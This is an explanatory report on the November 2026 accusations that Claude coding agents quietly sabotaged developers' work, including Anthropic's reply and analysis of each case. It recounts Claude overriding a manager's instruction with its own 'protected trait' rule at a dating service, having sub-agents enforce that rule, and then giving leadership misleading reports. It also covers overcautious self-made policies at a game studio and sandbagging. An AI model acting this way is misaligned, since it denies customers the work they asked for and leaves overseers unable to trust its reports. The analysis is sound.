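# The November 2026 accusations that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage developers' work

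## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

In late November 2026, several software developers accused Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, of secretly damaging their projects while appearing to help. The first complaints concerned machine-learning research, the work of building and training AI models, and some of the accusers believed that Anthropic had designed Claude to hold back possible competitors. Edwin Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications team, answered that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". In the same post, he admitted that the company had secretly limited some AI research on one model, Claude Fable 5, for two days in June, and called that "a mistake" (MadRobot, *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since Anthropic says it withdrew the June measure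 more than five months before the complaints, but the earlier secrecy gave developers a reason not to accept the denial without evidence.

### Timeline

- **9 June 2026.** Anthropic released Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented as the most capable model the company had ever made generally available. The hidden limits on AI research were in place from the start. Anthropic disclosed them in the model's system card, the long document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.
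- **10 June.** Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits, according to the account that Arbus gave in November and that KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German report on the dispute, summarises.
- **9 November.** The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. This time it announced a limit on some AI research skills.
- **24 November.** Pietro Schirano, a developer who had once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. (Some accounts date the post 25 November.) It had nearly three million views by the morning of the 28th.
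- **25 November.** Arbus sent Schirano a short public reply, and the two then took the conversation offline, as Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, recounts.
- **27 November.** More developers posted complaints, among them one who uses the name Astropulse and Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating service. On the same day EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the June limits as though they were still in force, and screenshots of the old system card were going round on X.
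- **28 November.** Arbus published his long reply. It was still the evening of Friday 27 November in the United States, which is why American reporters give the earlier date.
- **29 November.** The four most popular accusations had passed eleven million views between them, by the count in AI信息Gap's *马斯克发声！1100 万人围观 Claude「投毒」罗生门* (2026), and the first independent tests were appearing. Elon Musk, whose own company builds a competing model, had joined in with two posts.

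KIberblick noted that Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November, although Arbus wrote "we" throughout. The company's side therefore comes from one employee's posts and the product announcements and documentation that Anthropic had already published.

### The Claude models

Anthropic sells several lines of Claude, and the number after each name is the version. The company recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Fable 5.2 is moderately stronger and is intended for long and difficult technical jobs. On FrontierSWE v2, one of the coding tests reported on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%. The comparison matters because Anthropic says it held some of Fable 5.2's research skills at about the level of Opus 5.5. Those skills are weaker than they might have been, but still at the level of a strong model.

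Fable and Mythos are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but they have different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic lets anyone use it. Organisations with an approved purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. The arrangement goes back to the spring, when Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous to release to more than a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

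One of those safeguards is the fallback, which passes a flagged request to a weaker model. If Fable 5.2's filters flag a cybersecurity question, Opus 4.8 usually answers it, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. The filters sometimes flag harmless questions too. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

### How a coding agent works

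The developers were mostly describing Claude working as a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's program for this is Claude Code. The developer states a goal in ordinary language, such as making a training run faster. The model reads the project's files, writes a change, runs the program and reads the output, including error messages and timings. It then chooses the next change and repeats the cycle until it reports that it has finished or stops to ask a question, which can take hours. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to do loosely defined engineering work for days.

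On a large job, the agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents, which are further copies of a model, each with its own instructions. One might rewrite the code that loads the data while another runs tests. In its own trials, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". Each sub-agent sends a summary to the lead agent, which writes a summary for the developer. If a sub-agent leaves something out of its summary, it can be missing from the developer's summary too.

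Instructions pass the other way, from the lead agent to sub-agents, and can also go wrong. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long job an agent keeps notes for itself, which often include working rules ("do not change the data format"). A sub-agent that receives such a rule may be unable to tell whether it came from the developer or the lead agent. Arbus's main explanation for some of the complaints starts from this problem. Anthropic calls Claude's habit of clinging to rules it made up for itself in long tasks "overcaution".

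Developers rarely read every line that such a system produces. They look at the summary, whether the tests pass, and some final measurement. That is adequate for much ordinary software, where people soon notice a problem like a broken payment form. Mistakes in machine learning can be harder to notice. Suppose an agent picks a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. The training run still finishes normally and produces a model that works, but less well than it could have, and the developer often has nothing to compare it with.

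### Training-time limits and serving-time interventions

A company can limit its model's abilities before or after release. A training-time limit is set before release and applies to every user. Anthropic's example is writing kernels, which are small, heavily optimised programs that each run one operation on an AI chip. According to the company's announcement, it limited Fable 5.2's progress in this and a few related skills during training, and the model writes kernels about as well as Opus 5.5 does. A student and a rival laboratory who ask for the same kernel should get work of the same quality.

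A serving-time intervention changes the model's behaviour while it answers a particular request. The fallback is a simple example. If the cybersecurity filter flags a user's question to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user's next question, about a spreadsheet, goes to Fable 5.2 again. Such an intervention can be limited to certain topics, and in principle to certain customers. Anthropic can also switch it off quickly, as it did in June, whereas restoring a skill that training has held back would normally take more training.

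KIberblick lists the limit on kernel work for both Fable and Mythos because the limit is part of their underlying model. The cybersecurity filters are outside the model, so Anthropic can relax them for Mythos and keep them for Fable.

A limit can be public or secret whether it is applied in training or at serving time. The fallback and the June limits were both serving-time interventions, but only the fallback comes with a notice to the user. Anthropic announced the training-time limit on Fable 5.2 at launch.

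Arbus used these terms in his first reply to Schirano. "[W]e don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time," he wrote, adding that with Fable 5.2 the company had limited some AI research skills in training. The two statements describe different mechanisms, but to a reader who does not know the terms, the second sounds like an admission of what the first denies. A developer who only wanted a fast kernel may not care much which mechanism made it slow.

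### Four meanings of "sabotage"

Sabotage, strictly, means making work worse on purpose while appearing to help. In the November dispute, people used the word for four different situations, only some of which involve that intent. To distinguish them, suppose a developer asks Claude to write a kernel that will speed up the training of an image model, and leaves it working overnight. In the morning the code works, and Claude cheerfully summarizes what it did. Then another company's model makes the code 50% faster within minutes.

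Anthropic may have wanted the kernel to be slow. In that case, the company has trained Claude, or alters its behaviour at serving time, to give possible competitors poor work that looks like an honest effort. Pearl quotes a Reddit user who took this view, writing that "something engineered into the models" refuses to build things that could compete with it. If the company ordered the damage, it should be concentrated in AI research and look similar across unrelated customers, and work such as a tax calculator should be unaffected.

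The purpose may instead be the model's own. For example, Claude might write a slow kernel because it thinks it ought to prevent faster AI training, even though nobody at Anthropic asked it to. Kozloski made this type of accusation about his dating service. He said his logs showed Claude setting its own moral rules and passing them off through its sub-agents, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. A model acting this way would damage work it objects to, whether or not that work threatens Anthropic's business. The user might find an unrequested rule in the project, or a change the agent made and then quietly reversed.

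Sabotage differs from sandbagging and overcaution. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability without saying so, but it need not break anything. Overcaution is harder to classify. An overcautious agent does depart from what the user asked because of a rule it is following, but the aim is not to spoil the work.

The slow kernel could also be the best that Fable 5.2 can do, because Anthropic limited that skill in training. The purpose would then be Anthropic's rather than the model's. The user would get middling kernels on every attempt, whatever the project was for, and a customer with access to Mythos 5.2 would get the same. Tim Sweeney, the head of the game company Epic Games, replied to Arbus that silently weakening a model on the tasks of developers who compete with the company is sabotage, according to 新智元's *马斯克下场炮轰！Claude被曝投毒AI科研，官方辟谣大翻车* (2026). Whether that charge fits the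 training limit depends largely on what counts as "silently", since Anthropic announced the limit.

Finally, Claude may just have written a bad kernel. Models make more mistakes on unusual problems than on familiar ones. Ordinary mistakes should appear in every subject and in rival products too. KIberblick cites some commenters on the forum Hacker News who said that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make equally clumsy choices on problems that aren't well documented.

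In all four cases the developer sees code that runs, a confident summary and a disappointing number. A review by a rival model can show that a line is slow, but not why Claude wrote it. Asking Claude doesn't help much either. Schirano complained that it will admit to "a mistake" and explain nothing. According to 鞭牛士Bianews, Drew Breunig, a founder who wrote about the dispute on his blog, pointed out that models nearly always apologise when questioned this way, even when they made the right choice. The developer would therefore expect an apology in any of the four cases.

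A tester could narrow down the cause by giving Claude the same kernel job many times, saying in half the runs that the kernel is for a rival language model and in the other half that it is for a weather simulation. If the kernels are equally slow in both halves, limited ability or ordinary error would explain it. If only the rival's kernels are slow, the stated purpose of the work is affecting the result. The test would not show whether that effect came from Anthropic's orders or from the model itself. To settle that, an investigator would need to know how Anthropic trained the model and what the company does to requests on its servers.

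## What the developers say Claude did

The three best-known accusers published very different amounts of evidence. Pietro Schirano made a sweeping accusation without tying it to a specific project. Astropulse posted sample pictures and a list of faults in his code. Jake Kozloski released dated extracts from his company's logs. Of the three, only Kozloski's evidence lets outsiders follow Claude's decisions in order.

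### Schirano and "DoNotSabotage"

Schirano is chief executive of MagicPath. Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, describes him as a former Anthropic employee. But according to Pearl, his LinkedIn profile lists him as a contract engineer at Anthropic, and the profile is the better source. The connection probably gave his complaints some weight, though in the posts the press quotes, he complains as a customer and doesn't cite anything he learned at Anthropic.

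Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes Schirano's post: "It's genuinely unbelievable, and I think Anthropic should be held accountable." The post got more than 18,000 likes. It didn't name a project or a version of Claude, and it didn't show any code. Schirano may have given Anthropic the details privately. Arbus asked him for specifics and invited him to call, and 鞭牛士Bianews reports that he seems to have accepted.

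His phrase "at every stage" would include preparing the data, writing the training program, running it and measuring the resulting model. Faisal lists complaints about several of these stages from developers, who said that Claude scrambled data, ran the wrong code and refused jobs that other models accepted. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, adds the charge that Claude disguised what the code did. According to this account, the documentation described one mechanism, the training code used another, and developers had to press Claude hard before it admitted the difference.

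Such a mismatch would harm a researcher more than slow code would. Suppose she wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one. According to the notes, the program used the new method. The result is poor, so she drops the idea. If the program actually used the old method, she has rejected a possibly good idea and has no reason to look at it again.

Schirano's remedy was a "skill" called "DoNotSabotage". A skill is a set of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of job. This one redirects work from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. That keeps Claude away from his research, but it doesn't let him compare the models, because only one of them does each job.

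### Astropulse's image model

Astropulse, who works on AI-generated pixel art, says he doubted Schirano's post until he tried a comparison on a project of his own. He then published pictures from two image models he had trained on his own work. He built one with Claude's help and trained it for 24,000 steps, and built the other with Gemini Neon and trained it for only 4,000. Each step is a small adjustment to the model, made after measuring its errors on a batch of pictures. Astropulse judged the pictures from the Claude project worse, even though that model had trained for six times as many steps.

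Some reports seem to count Astropulse's complaint twice. Faisal describes a developer called "Jacob" who, on 26 November, called the problem "very very real" and compared Claude at 24,000 steps with Gemini Neon at 4,000. Astropulse gave the same figures. MadRobot dates Astropulse's post to the 27th, but an evening post in America carries the next day's date in Europe. "Jacob" and Astropulse are almost certainly the same person.

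An audit of the code listed specific faults, and 虎嗅网 describes most of them. They are easier to follow with some background on how an image model uses words. A component called a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Further layers pass the embedding to the part of the network that draws the picture, so that the picture follows the caption. Engineers call this text conditioning.

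Astropulse had told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning, and the audit found that Claude had frozen it. A frozen component stays the same while the rest of the model learns. If an artist's captions use a phrase like "idle frame, side view" in a special way, it is harder for a model with frozen conditioning to learn that meaning. Freezing lowers quality but does not slow training, and it usually makes training a little faster because the program has fewer numbers to adjust.

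Claude had also failed to cache the embeddings, although Astropulse had asked for that. A cache stores a result so that the program doesn't have to compute it again. If a training set has 10,000 captioned pictures and training uses each one 20 times, the text encoder runs 10,000 times with a cache and 200,000 times without one. The repeated work doesn't make the finished model worse, but the developer pays for the extra computing time.

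The next fault concerned gradient accumulation, a technique for working within the limited memory of an AI chip. If the chip has room for eight pictures and the developer wants each adjustment to the model to reflect 32, the program works through four groups of eight, adds up the corrections they suggest and then makes a single adjustment. According to the audit, Claude's code went through this process four to six times in every training step, which would make each step take several times as long. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether each pass used new pictures, which would at least have given the model more to learn from, or the same ones, which would have added nothing.

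Astropulse's last complaint was that the training run included too few high-resolution samples. A model trained on few large, sharp pictures tends to blur small features. This badly hurts pixel art, where a single misplaced dot can spoil a face.

These faults do not all support the same accusation. Astropulse compared his two models by the number of steps, so slower steps would not affect the comparison. The missing cache and the repeated accumulation would have wasted his time and money, but they cannot explain why the pictures looked worse after 24,000 steps. Only the frozen conditioning and the shortage of sharp samples could explain that. The frozen conditioning is the more serious of the two because Claude did the opposite of what he had explicitly instructed.

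Astropulse's case is stronger if Claude froze the text encoder without caching its embeddings. Caching is only safe when the encoder is frozen, because any change to the encoder makes the cached embeddings out of date. A programmer who freezes it can cache everything and get a large saving. If the encoder was part of what Claude froze, Astropulse gave up quality without getting that saving. Someone who wanted to waste his time might choose this arrangement. Some simple, publicly available training scripts also work this way, so an agent that lost track of its instructions and fell back on a familiar pattern would write the same code.

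Astropulse had asked Gemini Neon to audit his other projects, and in a second post he reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". According to KIberblick, the audit described "active decisions" to slow down his tools. When he removed Claude's changes, inference (running a finished model, in his case to produce a picture) became 1.6 times faster, so a picture that took eight seconds would now take five. He said he would stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved".

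The second post extended the accusation from one bad training run to a pattern. It also added a speed-up figure, which other people could in principle check by timing the old and new code on the same machine. The phrase "active decisions" is only an interpretation generated by a rival model.

The published accounts of both men's posts leave out which Claude model they were using. The announced training-time limit applies to Fable 5.2 and not to Opus 5.5, so it might explain part of Astropulse's trouble only if he was using Fable 5.2.

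### Kozloski's logs

Kozloski's company, Keeper, is a matchmaking service that uses AI to predict which members will suit each other. Its attraction model estimates whether one member will like another's looks, taking into account what members say they want. Keeper has about 745,000 lines of code and four engineers, so nobody there could have read every change a coding agent made.

On 27 November, Kozloski wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" that made Keeper's attraction model disregard what members had said about skin tone, and that it had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates members' IQ. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the logs and says Kozloski found the changes through an audit by Gemini 4 Neon.

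The audit found rules in Keeper's live code that treated skin tone as a protected field, one the matching system should not use. Kozloski published a unit test, a small automatic check of a single piece of code, to show the effect. In the test, a member marks light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the system discards the whole entry, including the preference for blue eyes. Keeper's own evaluation found that the matching had left out the preferences of roughly 6.5% of the members who had written down preferences about looks. Keeper is now restoring those preferences.

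Even someone determined to keep skin tone out of a dating service would have no reason to discard eye colour. So the rule may have been deliberate, but the code that implemented it was crude, and some of the harm to Keeper's members was probably accidental.

Kozloski also published what he called "receipts", a timeline compiled from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of proposed code changes. It begins on 15 October, when an engineer told Claude to benchmark every preference about looks that members had stated, explicitly including hair colour, eye colour and skin tone.

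On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked for both members' ethnicities to go into the attraction model and said each feature should stay unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. About an hour later, a planning sub-agent labelled ethnicity a protected trait and reversed the default, so that the model would not use ethnicity unless the company's leadership approved. Half an hour after that, another sub-agent, whose job was to criticise the plan, extended the restriction to skin tone, which nobody had asked Claude to restrict.

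"Protected trait" is a term from discrimination law for characteristics, such as race, that an employer or lender may not hold against people. A model trained on a lot of text about hiring and lending software could easily apply the idea to a dating service, where members choose partners for themselves. That would explain where the rule came from, but it does not excuse the agent for applying it after the person in charge had said the opposite.

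Two days later, on 22 October, Claude recorded that the restriction would stand unless the machine-learning lead objected. It then shortened a Slack update for the leadership, and the shorter version no longer mentioned skin tone. Later the same day, it told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences should be kept, while another sub-agent was removing them and describing the removal as a correction. The timeline ends on 19 November with a draft update for the leadership, in which Claude said that all stated preferences were working and did not mention the exclusions.

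Kozloski interprets this as the model inventing an ethical rule and laundering it through its sub-agents, meaning that one sub-agent's suggestion came back to the others looking like company policy. If the logs are genuine and complete, it is hard to dispute that the model invented the rule, since the extracts show where the rule appeared and that it contradicted an instruction.

Whether Claude meant to conceal the rule is more open to argument. A rule that stands unless somebody objects is fair only if the people who could object hear about it, and Claude cut the relevant words from an update to those people. But it cut them while shortening the text, and agents often lose details that way. Its assurance to the engineer could have been a lie, or one part of the system may have lacked information about what another part was doing. The draft of 19 November is stronger evidence of concealment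 because it falsely claimed that every preference was working, though an agent that had lost track of its own earlier rule might have written it in good faith.

There is much less evidence for the accusation about the IQ model than for the one about skin tone, for which there are logs. Kozloski made both accusations in the same sentence, but on 29 November he was still gathering the material to support the IQ claim.

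Kozloski selected all the published extracts himself. He offered to show the originals to independent researchers in a live screen-sharing session, which is more than the other accusers did. Pearl described the same post and added that it supports the charge only if Kozloski's description is accurate.

Mark (2026) says the model was Claude Opus 5.5 in *Claude secretly rewrites dating app code*, a post on an investment blog. This is a weak source, but the dates fit. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that Anthropic published a system card for Opus 5.5 in September. Keeper's sub-agents wrote their rules in October. Fable 5.2 did not come out until 9 November, so the limit Anthropic placed on that model's research skills cannot have caused what happened at Keeper.

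### How people responded to Keeper

Many people who saw Kozloski's posts were more interested in his product than in Claude's conduct. Pearl quoted an X user who summed up the complaint as Claude refusing to help with "a race and iq based dating app". According to 鞭牛士Bianews, a Bluesky user was amazed that anyone would publicly admit that Claude wouldn't help him build a digital version of skull calipers. The joke refers to how old racial pseudoscience measured people's heads.

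Kozloski replied on behalf of his customers that "silently imposing your ideology on paying customers' products" was "despicable hubris", and that in this case it made it harder for people to find a spouse.

He may be right about the agent even if his opponents are right about the product. If Claude had stopped on 20 October and told the machine-learning lead that it would not use ethnicity in the model, Keeper could have argued, changed the design or switched to a different tool, and no member's stated preferences would have disappeared unnoticed. People who dislike the service could approve of that refusal. But they might be much less pleased that a coding agent can rewrite a customer's instructions on moral grounds and then tell management that everything is working, because they would not always share its morals.

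### Reddit and Tim Sweeney

On Reddit, Schirano's post started a long thread in which many users described similar trouble and suspected Anthropic of holding back competitors. The user Singular23 stated the suspicion most directly, in the remark about Claude refusing to make things that can "compete with it". 鞭牛士Bianews, summarising TechCrunch's report, describes Singular23 as certain of it.

Singular23 described Claude refusing work, which is not sabotage, because the user knows at once that the job is not done and can take it elsewhere. Some of Claude's refusals in this area are also official policy. Faisal found that Anthropic's developer documentation has a category of refusal for work that "could help with the development of competing AI models". So Singular23 is right that Anthropic built in some resistance to competing work, but the charge that Claude pretends to help with such work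 and then spoils it needs other evidence.

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, also complained on X, calling Claude's behaviour "terrible" and saying that it had interrupted his research in set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections of objects and with infinity. He later clarified that he was criticising Anthropic's measure against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, rather than sabotage. Before he clarified this, his complaint had looked like strong support for the accusers because he is a famous programmer. *Anthropic заподозрила главу Epic Games в краже технологий. Виновата математика* (Antipov, 2026) likewise reports that Claude mistook Sweeney's attempt to do mathematics for an attempt to steal a model.

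That could plausibly happen because someone who wants to copy a model's reasoning asks it many hard questions and collects the detailed answers. A person exploring set theory with Claude does much the same, and an automatic filter cannot detect the difference in purpose. Sweeney's annoyance was fair, and false alarms like this harm honest users. But he noticed the interruption and could object immediately, whereas Astropulse and Kozloski say they knew nothing until they had another model inspect the code. Sweeney's case is evidence that the filter is too sensitive. His broader argument about limits on competitors does not depend on what happened to his set theory.

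### The discussion on Hacker News

Programmers argued at length about Astropulse's pictures on Hacker News, a forum where readers vote for links. The thread passed 660 points, according to MadRobot. Faisal reports that some developers tried to reproduce the behaviour and others attributed it to ordinary model errors.

The sceptics said they had seen Codex make equally clumsy choices on poorly documented problems. Training an image model on one artist's pixel art, with special instructions about which parts of the model to freeze, is also poorly documented.

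Their experience does not settle Astropulse's case, because he had compared Claude with Gemini Neon, and Codex may be clumsy where Neon is not. Neon could also have produced better pictures because it was a better model, without anyone having held Claude back. At most, he showed that Neon did better on his project, and people who use several coding agents often see such differences. His case for sabotage therefore depended on Claude having disobeyed the instruction about freezing, and on similar faults in his other projects.

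### Why the accusers see a pattern

Developers are used to bad code from AI models and do not normally suspect the manufacturer of causing it on purpose. The accusers give several reasons for thinking this case is different.

One reason for suspicion is that Claude failed at easy tasks. Storing embeddings is routine for a strong coding model, and so is leaving a component unfrozen when told to. When a capable agent gets such things wrong, against instructions, in several projects belonging to the same person, carelessness begins to look like a poor explanation. The agent's reports made the impression worse, especially the draft for Keeper's leadership, in which it wrote that everything was working.

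Another reason is that, within four days, people with no business connection to each other described hidden damage to their work. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Astropulse went looking for faults after reading Schirano's post, and Kozloski went public after both of them. Once the accusation had spread, thousands of developers had a reason to ask a second model to search their projects for sabotage. Those who found slow code had much more reason to post than those who found nothing.

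The cases also point to different motives. A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would gain nothing from deleting skin-tone preferences on a dating service, and a model that objected to racial matching would be unlikely to show it by failing to cache pixel art captions. Keeper's accusation is therefore against Claude and Astropulse's is against Anthropic, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

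Motive matters a great deal to those who blame Anthropic. The company sells a coding agent to people who build AI, including some whose products compete with its own. It went public on 19 November, five days before Schirano's post. Wright describes critics who already believed that Anthropic was using talk of safety to hide an ambition for monopoly. To them, the limit on research skills in Fable 5.2 showed that the company was willing to act on it.

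One X user whom Wright quotes at length argued that Anthropic contradicts itself. The company keeps warning that nobody knows how to align AI models reliably and that the science of looking inside them is in its infancy, yet it says it can hold back a few research skills and leave everything else intact. "One of these cannot be true if the other is," the user wrote. Both claims can be true, because a laboratory can test a model before and after a change and find the other skills unharmed without understanding how the network works inside, much as a doctor can check a drug for side effects without knowing how the drug acts. But the laboratory only learns about the skills it tests, so the user's worry that a limit on kernel work might also affect, say, the training code for a pixel-art model is reasonable.

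The precedent of the hidden limits in June did the most to turn suspicion into belief. Faisal treats a circulating excerpt from the old system card as unverified, but it matches a passage that Pearl quotes from the card itself, so it was genuine but out of date. Without that precedent, a developer who saw unexplained bad code would probably have blamed the model, but after June developers had a known mechanism to suspect.

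The June limits also changed how the accusers treat the lack of a warning. A developer who saw no fallback notice could normally take that as a sign that no safeguard was involved. The user in Wright's article instead treated the missing notice as part of his complaint, writing that with "no classifier delivering a visible refusal", you cannot tell that anything is happening "until you look at the results". Anthropic cannot answer that complaint by pointing out that no notice appeared.

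## Anthropic's answer

As of 29 November, Anthropic's fullest reply to the accusations was a long post that Edwin Arbus had published on X the day before. Pearl describes him as a spokesperson, 新智元 as a member of the communications team, and 虎嗅网 as the head of that team. Anthropic did not answer Pearl's request for comment.

### What Arbus denied

He mainly denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. Later in the post he added, "We're not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work." Both statements are about Anthropic's intentions. They address the charge that the company ordered the damage, but not Kozloski's accusation, which is against the model. A company can truthfully deny having taught a behaviour that its training produced by accident. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, although nobody wanted it to.

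Arbus also responded to the audits by rival models. He wrote that Claude "sometimes makes mistakes" and that other agents might find them, but that this does not make them sabotage. He is right that an audit proves little by itself. A fresh reviewer will find faults in almost any large project, and a model told to look for sabotage is likely to describe ordinary faults that way. A fairer audit would give Gemini Neon similar code from several authors, with their names removed, and compare the faults it found in each. The published accounts of Astropulse's and Kozloski's audits describe no such comparison. Still, Arbus's point applies better to slow or clumsy code than to code that does the opposite of what the user asked, as Claude's did when it froze Astropulse's text conditioning.

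On AI research, Arbus repeated that Anthropic does not degrade Claude's answers at serving time, except on the two days in June. According to KIberblick's summary of the post, the safeguards now either block a request openly or pass it to another model and notify the user. Arbus said the limit on Fable 5.2 is separate and reduces what the model can do, but does not silently spoil anyone's work.

He attributed some of the alarm to screenshots of "an outdated Fable 5 system card". This was a fair correction, but the developers' own evidence, Astropulse's pictures and Kozloski's logs, did not depend on the card.

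Arbus supported the post with links to Anthropic's launch announcement, its developer documentation, and a test by Xinya Du, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas. The test measured how well Claude writes kernels when told what they are for. None of this material explains why an agent would rewrite the rules of a dating service, which Arbus attributed to overcaution.

### What Anthropic means by overcaution

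Arbus said that, "as far as we can tell", "some reports" looked like the result of overcaution, Claude's habit of clinging to its own rules. He did not say which reports. KIberblick's summary changes "some" to "many", which makes his claim sound broader.

Anthropic had described a similar problem before the dispute began, so it did not invent the problem in late November to explain away the complaints. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its guide for developers, was online by 11 November and includes a section called "Keep caution from piling up" for developers whose agents "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work". The guide also covers removing lines from the notes and rules that agents carry with them.

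However, the symptoms in the guide are milder than those the developers reported. An agent that keeps asking for permission is annoying, but its user can see what is wrong. If an agent leaves a routine job undone, somebody will usually notice when they look for the result. Keeper and Astropulse complained of changes they had not noticed at the time.

### The mobile-game studio

One reply to Arbus's post came from a mobile-game studio whose complaint closely matched his description. While looking for the cause of a fault, the studio found that Claude had treated a four-day-old draft with no legal force as binding regulation. Claude had then added 58 policies of its own to the code. According to 新智元, these cut off advertising tracking for 60% of users and hid 87% of advertising revenue. The studio said it had wasted tens of thousands of dollars and needed a week to clean up.

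新智元 doesn't explain how one draft became 58 policies. The way coding agents work suggests a likely sequence, though the details here are guesswork.

Suppose the studio asked Claude to rework the code that shows advertisements, a job of many hours. Partway through, the agent comes across the draft and has to decide whether the game may go on tracking players as before. It could stop and ask, but companies train these agents to use their initiative, so it carries on under a provisional rule that it will treat the draft as if it were in force until somebody confirms. At this point the rule is a reasonable precaution. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) warns, however, that users can mistake this kind of initiative for sabotage.

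The agent then writes the rule in its notes. Because notes are short, "treat the draft as in force until somebody confirms" can easily become "the draft is in force", which drops both the doubt and the reminder to check. An agent that reads the note three hours later can't tell that the rule began as a guess.

Next, the lead agent hands parts of the job to sub-agents and includes the rule in their instructions. The tracking sub-agent works out what the draft would require of its files and writes several narrower rules, and the revenue reports sub-agent does the same. A single false assumption can so produce dozens of policies that each follow sensibly from it.

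Finally, the sub-agents report that their code now complies with the regulation, and the lead agent takes this as confirmation that the regulation exists. By the next day, the rule is in the notes, the code and perhaps the tests. An agent starting a new session would see it as the studio's decision, and if a programmer tried to restore the tracking, the agent might undo the change because it seems to break company policy.

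A studio like this relies on tracking to learn which advertisements bring in players and how much those players earn for the game. If the 60% of users who lost tracking accounted for all of the hidden 87% of revenue, they must have brought in about four and a half times as much per person, on average, as the other users. That could happen if they lived mostly in rich countries, where advertisers pay more. Otherwise, some of the 58 policies must have hidden revenue that came from players the game was still tracking.

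The studio may also have received the revenue that was hidden from its reports. On a day when it earned $10,000 from advertisements, the reports would have shown $1,300, even if the full amount reached its bank account. The danger is that managers act on the wrong number, for instance by cancelling a profitable campaign. The tens of thousands of dollars therefore probably measure the damage better than the 87% does.

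All these figures come from the studio and were reported in only one article, which is openly hostile to Anthropic and names neither the studio nor the draft. They deserve less weight than Kozloski's dated logs. 新智元 tells the story to embarrass Arbus, but if it is true, it mostly supports him. A company trying to hold back rivals would have no reason to sabotage this work, because a mobile game does not compete with Anthropic and advertising code has nothing to do with AI research.

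### How well the explanation fits

In Keeper's logs, a rule hardened in much the same way, from a default that the leadership could lift to a restriction that sub-agents enforced as a correction. Kozloski and Arbus describe this kind of behaviour in similar terms.

They differ over why nobody at Keeper knew. Overcaution can explain why the rule survived, but not why the updates to the leadership were misleading. A cautious agent ought to tell its managers more than they want to hear, like the agents in Anthropic's guide that ask for too many approvals. Careless summarising may have been to blame, but that is a different fault, and Arbus did not mention it.

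The word "overcaution" also understates what Claude did at Keeper. The game studio had apparently given no instruction about the draft, so Claude decided for itself what to do. At Keeper, Claude accepted a decision by the person in charge, then overrode it with a rule of its own.

This explanation fits Astropulse's complaint less well, although it could account for some parts. Programmers often freeze a text encoder to protect what it has already learned, so an agent might have made itself a rule against altering it. The agent might also have used few high-resolution pictures to avoid running out of memory. Both would be precautions, even if the first went against an explicit instruction.

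The repeated computation is much harder to explain as caution. Repeating the gradient accumulation within each training step protects nothing and looks more like a programming error, such as a loop in the wrong place. An agent with a rule against relying on stored results might have refused to cache the embeddings, but that explanation is strained because the user had asked for a cache. Mistakes, which Arbus said Claude sometimes makes, explain these faults better than overcaution does.

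Astropulse reported a 1.6-fold speed-up after removing Claude's changes. Cautious programmers add checks to their code, such as confirming that a file is complete before using it, and too many checks make a program slow. Arbus's explanation would fit the speed-up if Claude's changes were mostly checks of this kind, but not if they were pointless repeated calculations. Press accounts of the audit don't list what Astropulse removed, so they don't show which it was.

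Overcaution can be tested for, because if Claude was following a rule, the rule should appear somewhere in its notes, its instructions to sub-agents or the comments in its code. Kozloski found such a rule in his logs, and the studio counted 58. An entry such as "do not reuse stored embeddings" in Astropulse's logs would be good evidence for Arbus's explanation. The absence of such an entry would make an ordinary error more likely, but it would not rule out deliberate damage.

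Refusals need a different check, because either the agent or a filter may have stopped the job. Anthropic's guide mentions agents that hold back routine work, and an agent might turn down a harmless job out of overcaution. The company's filters also block some AI research, and KIberblick notes Anthropic's warning that harmless machine-learning work can set them off. When a filter blocks a request, a program connected directly to Claude receives a code giving the reason, so a developer who finds the code knows a filter was responsible.

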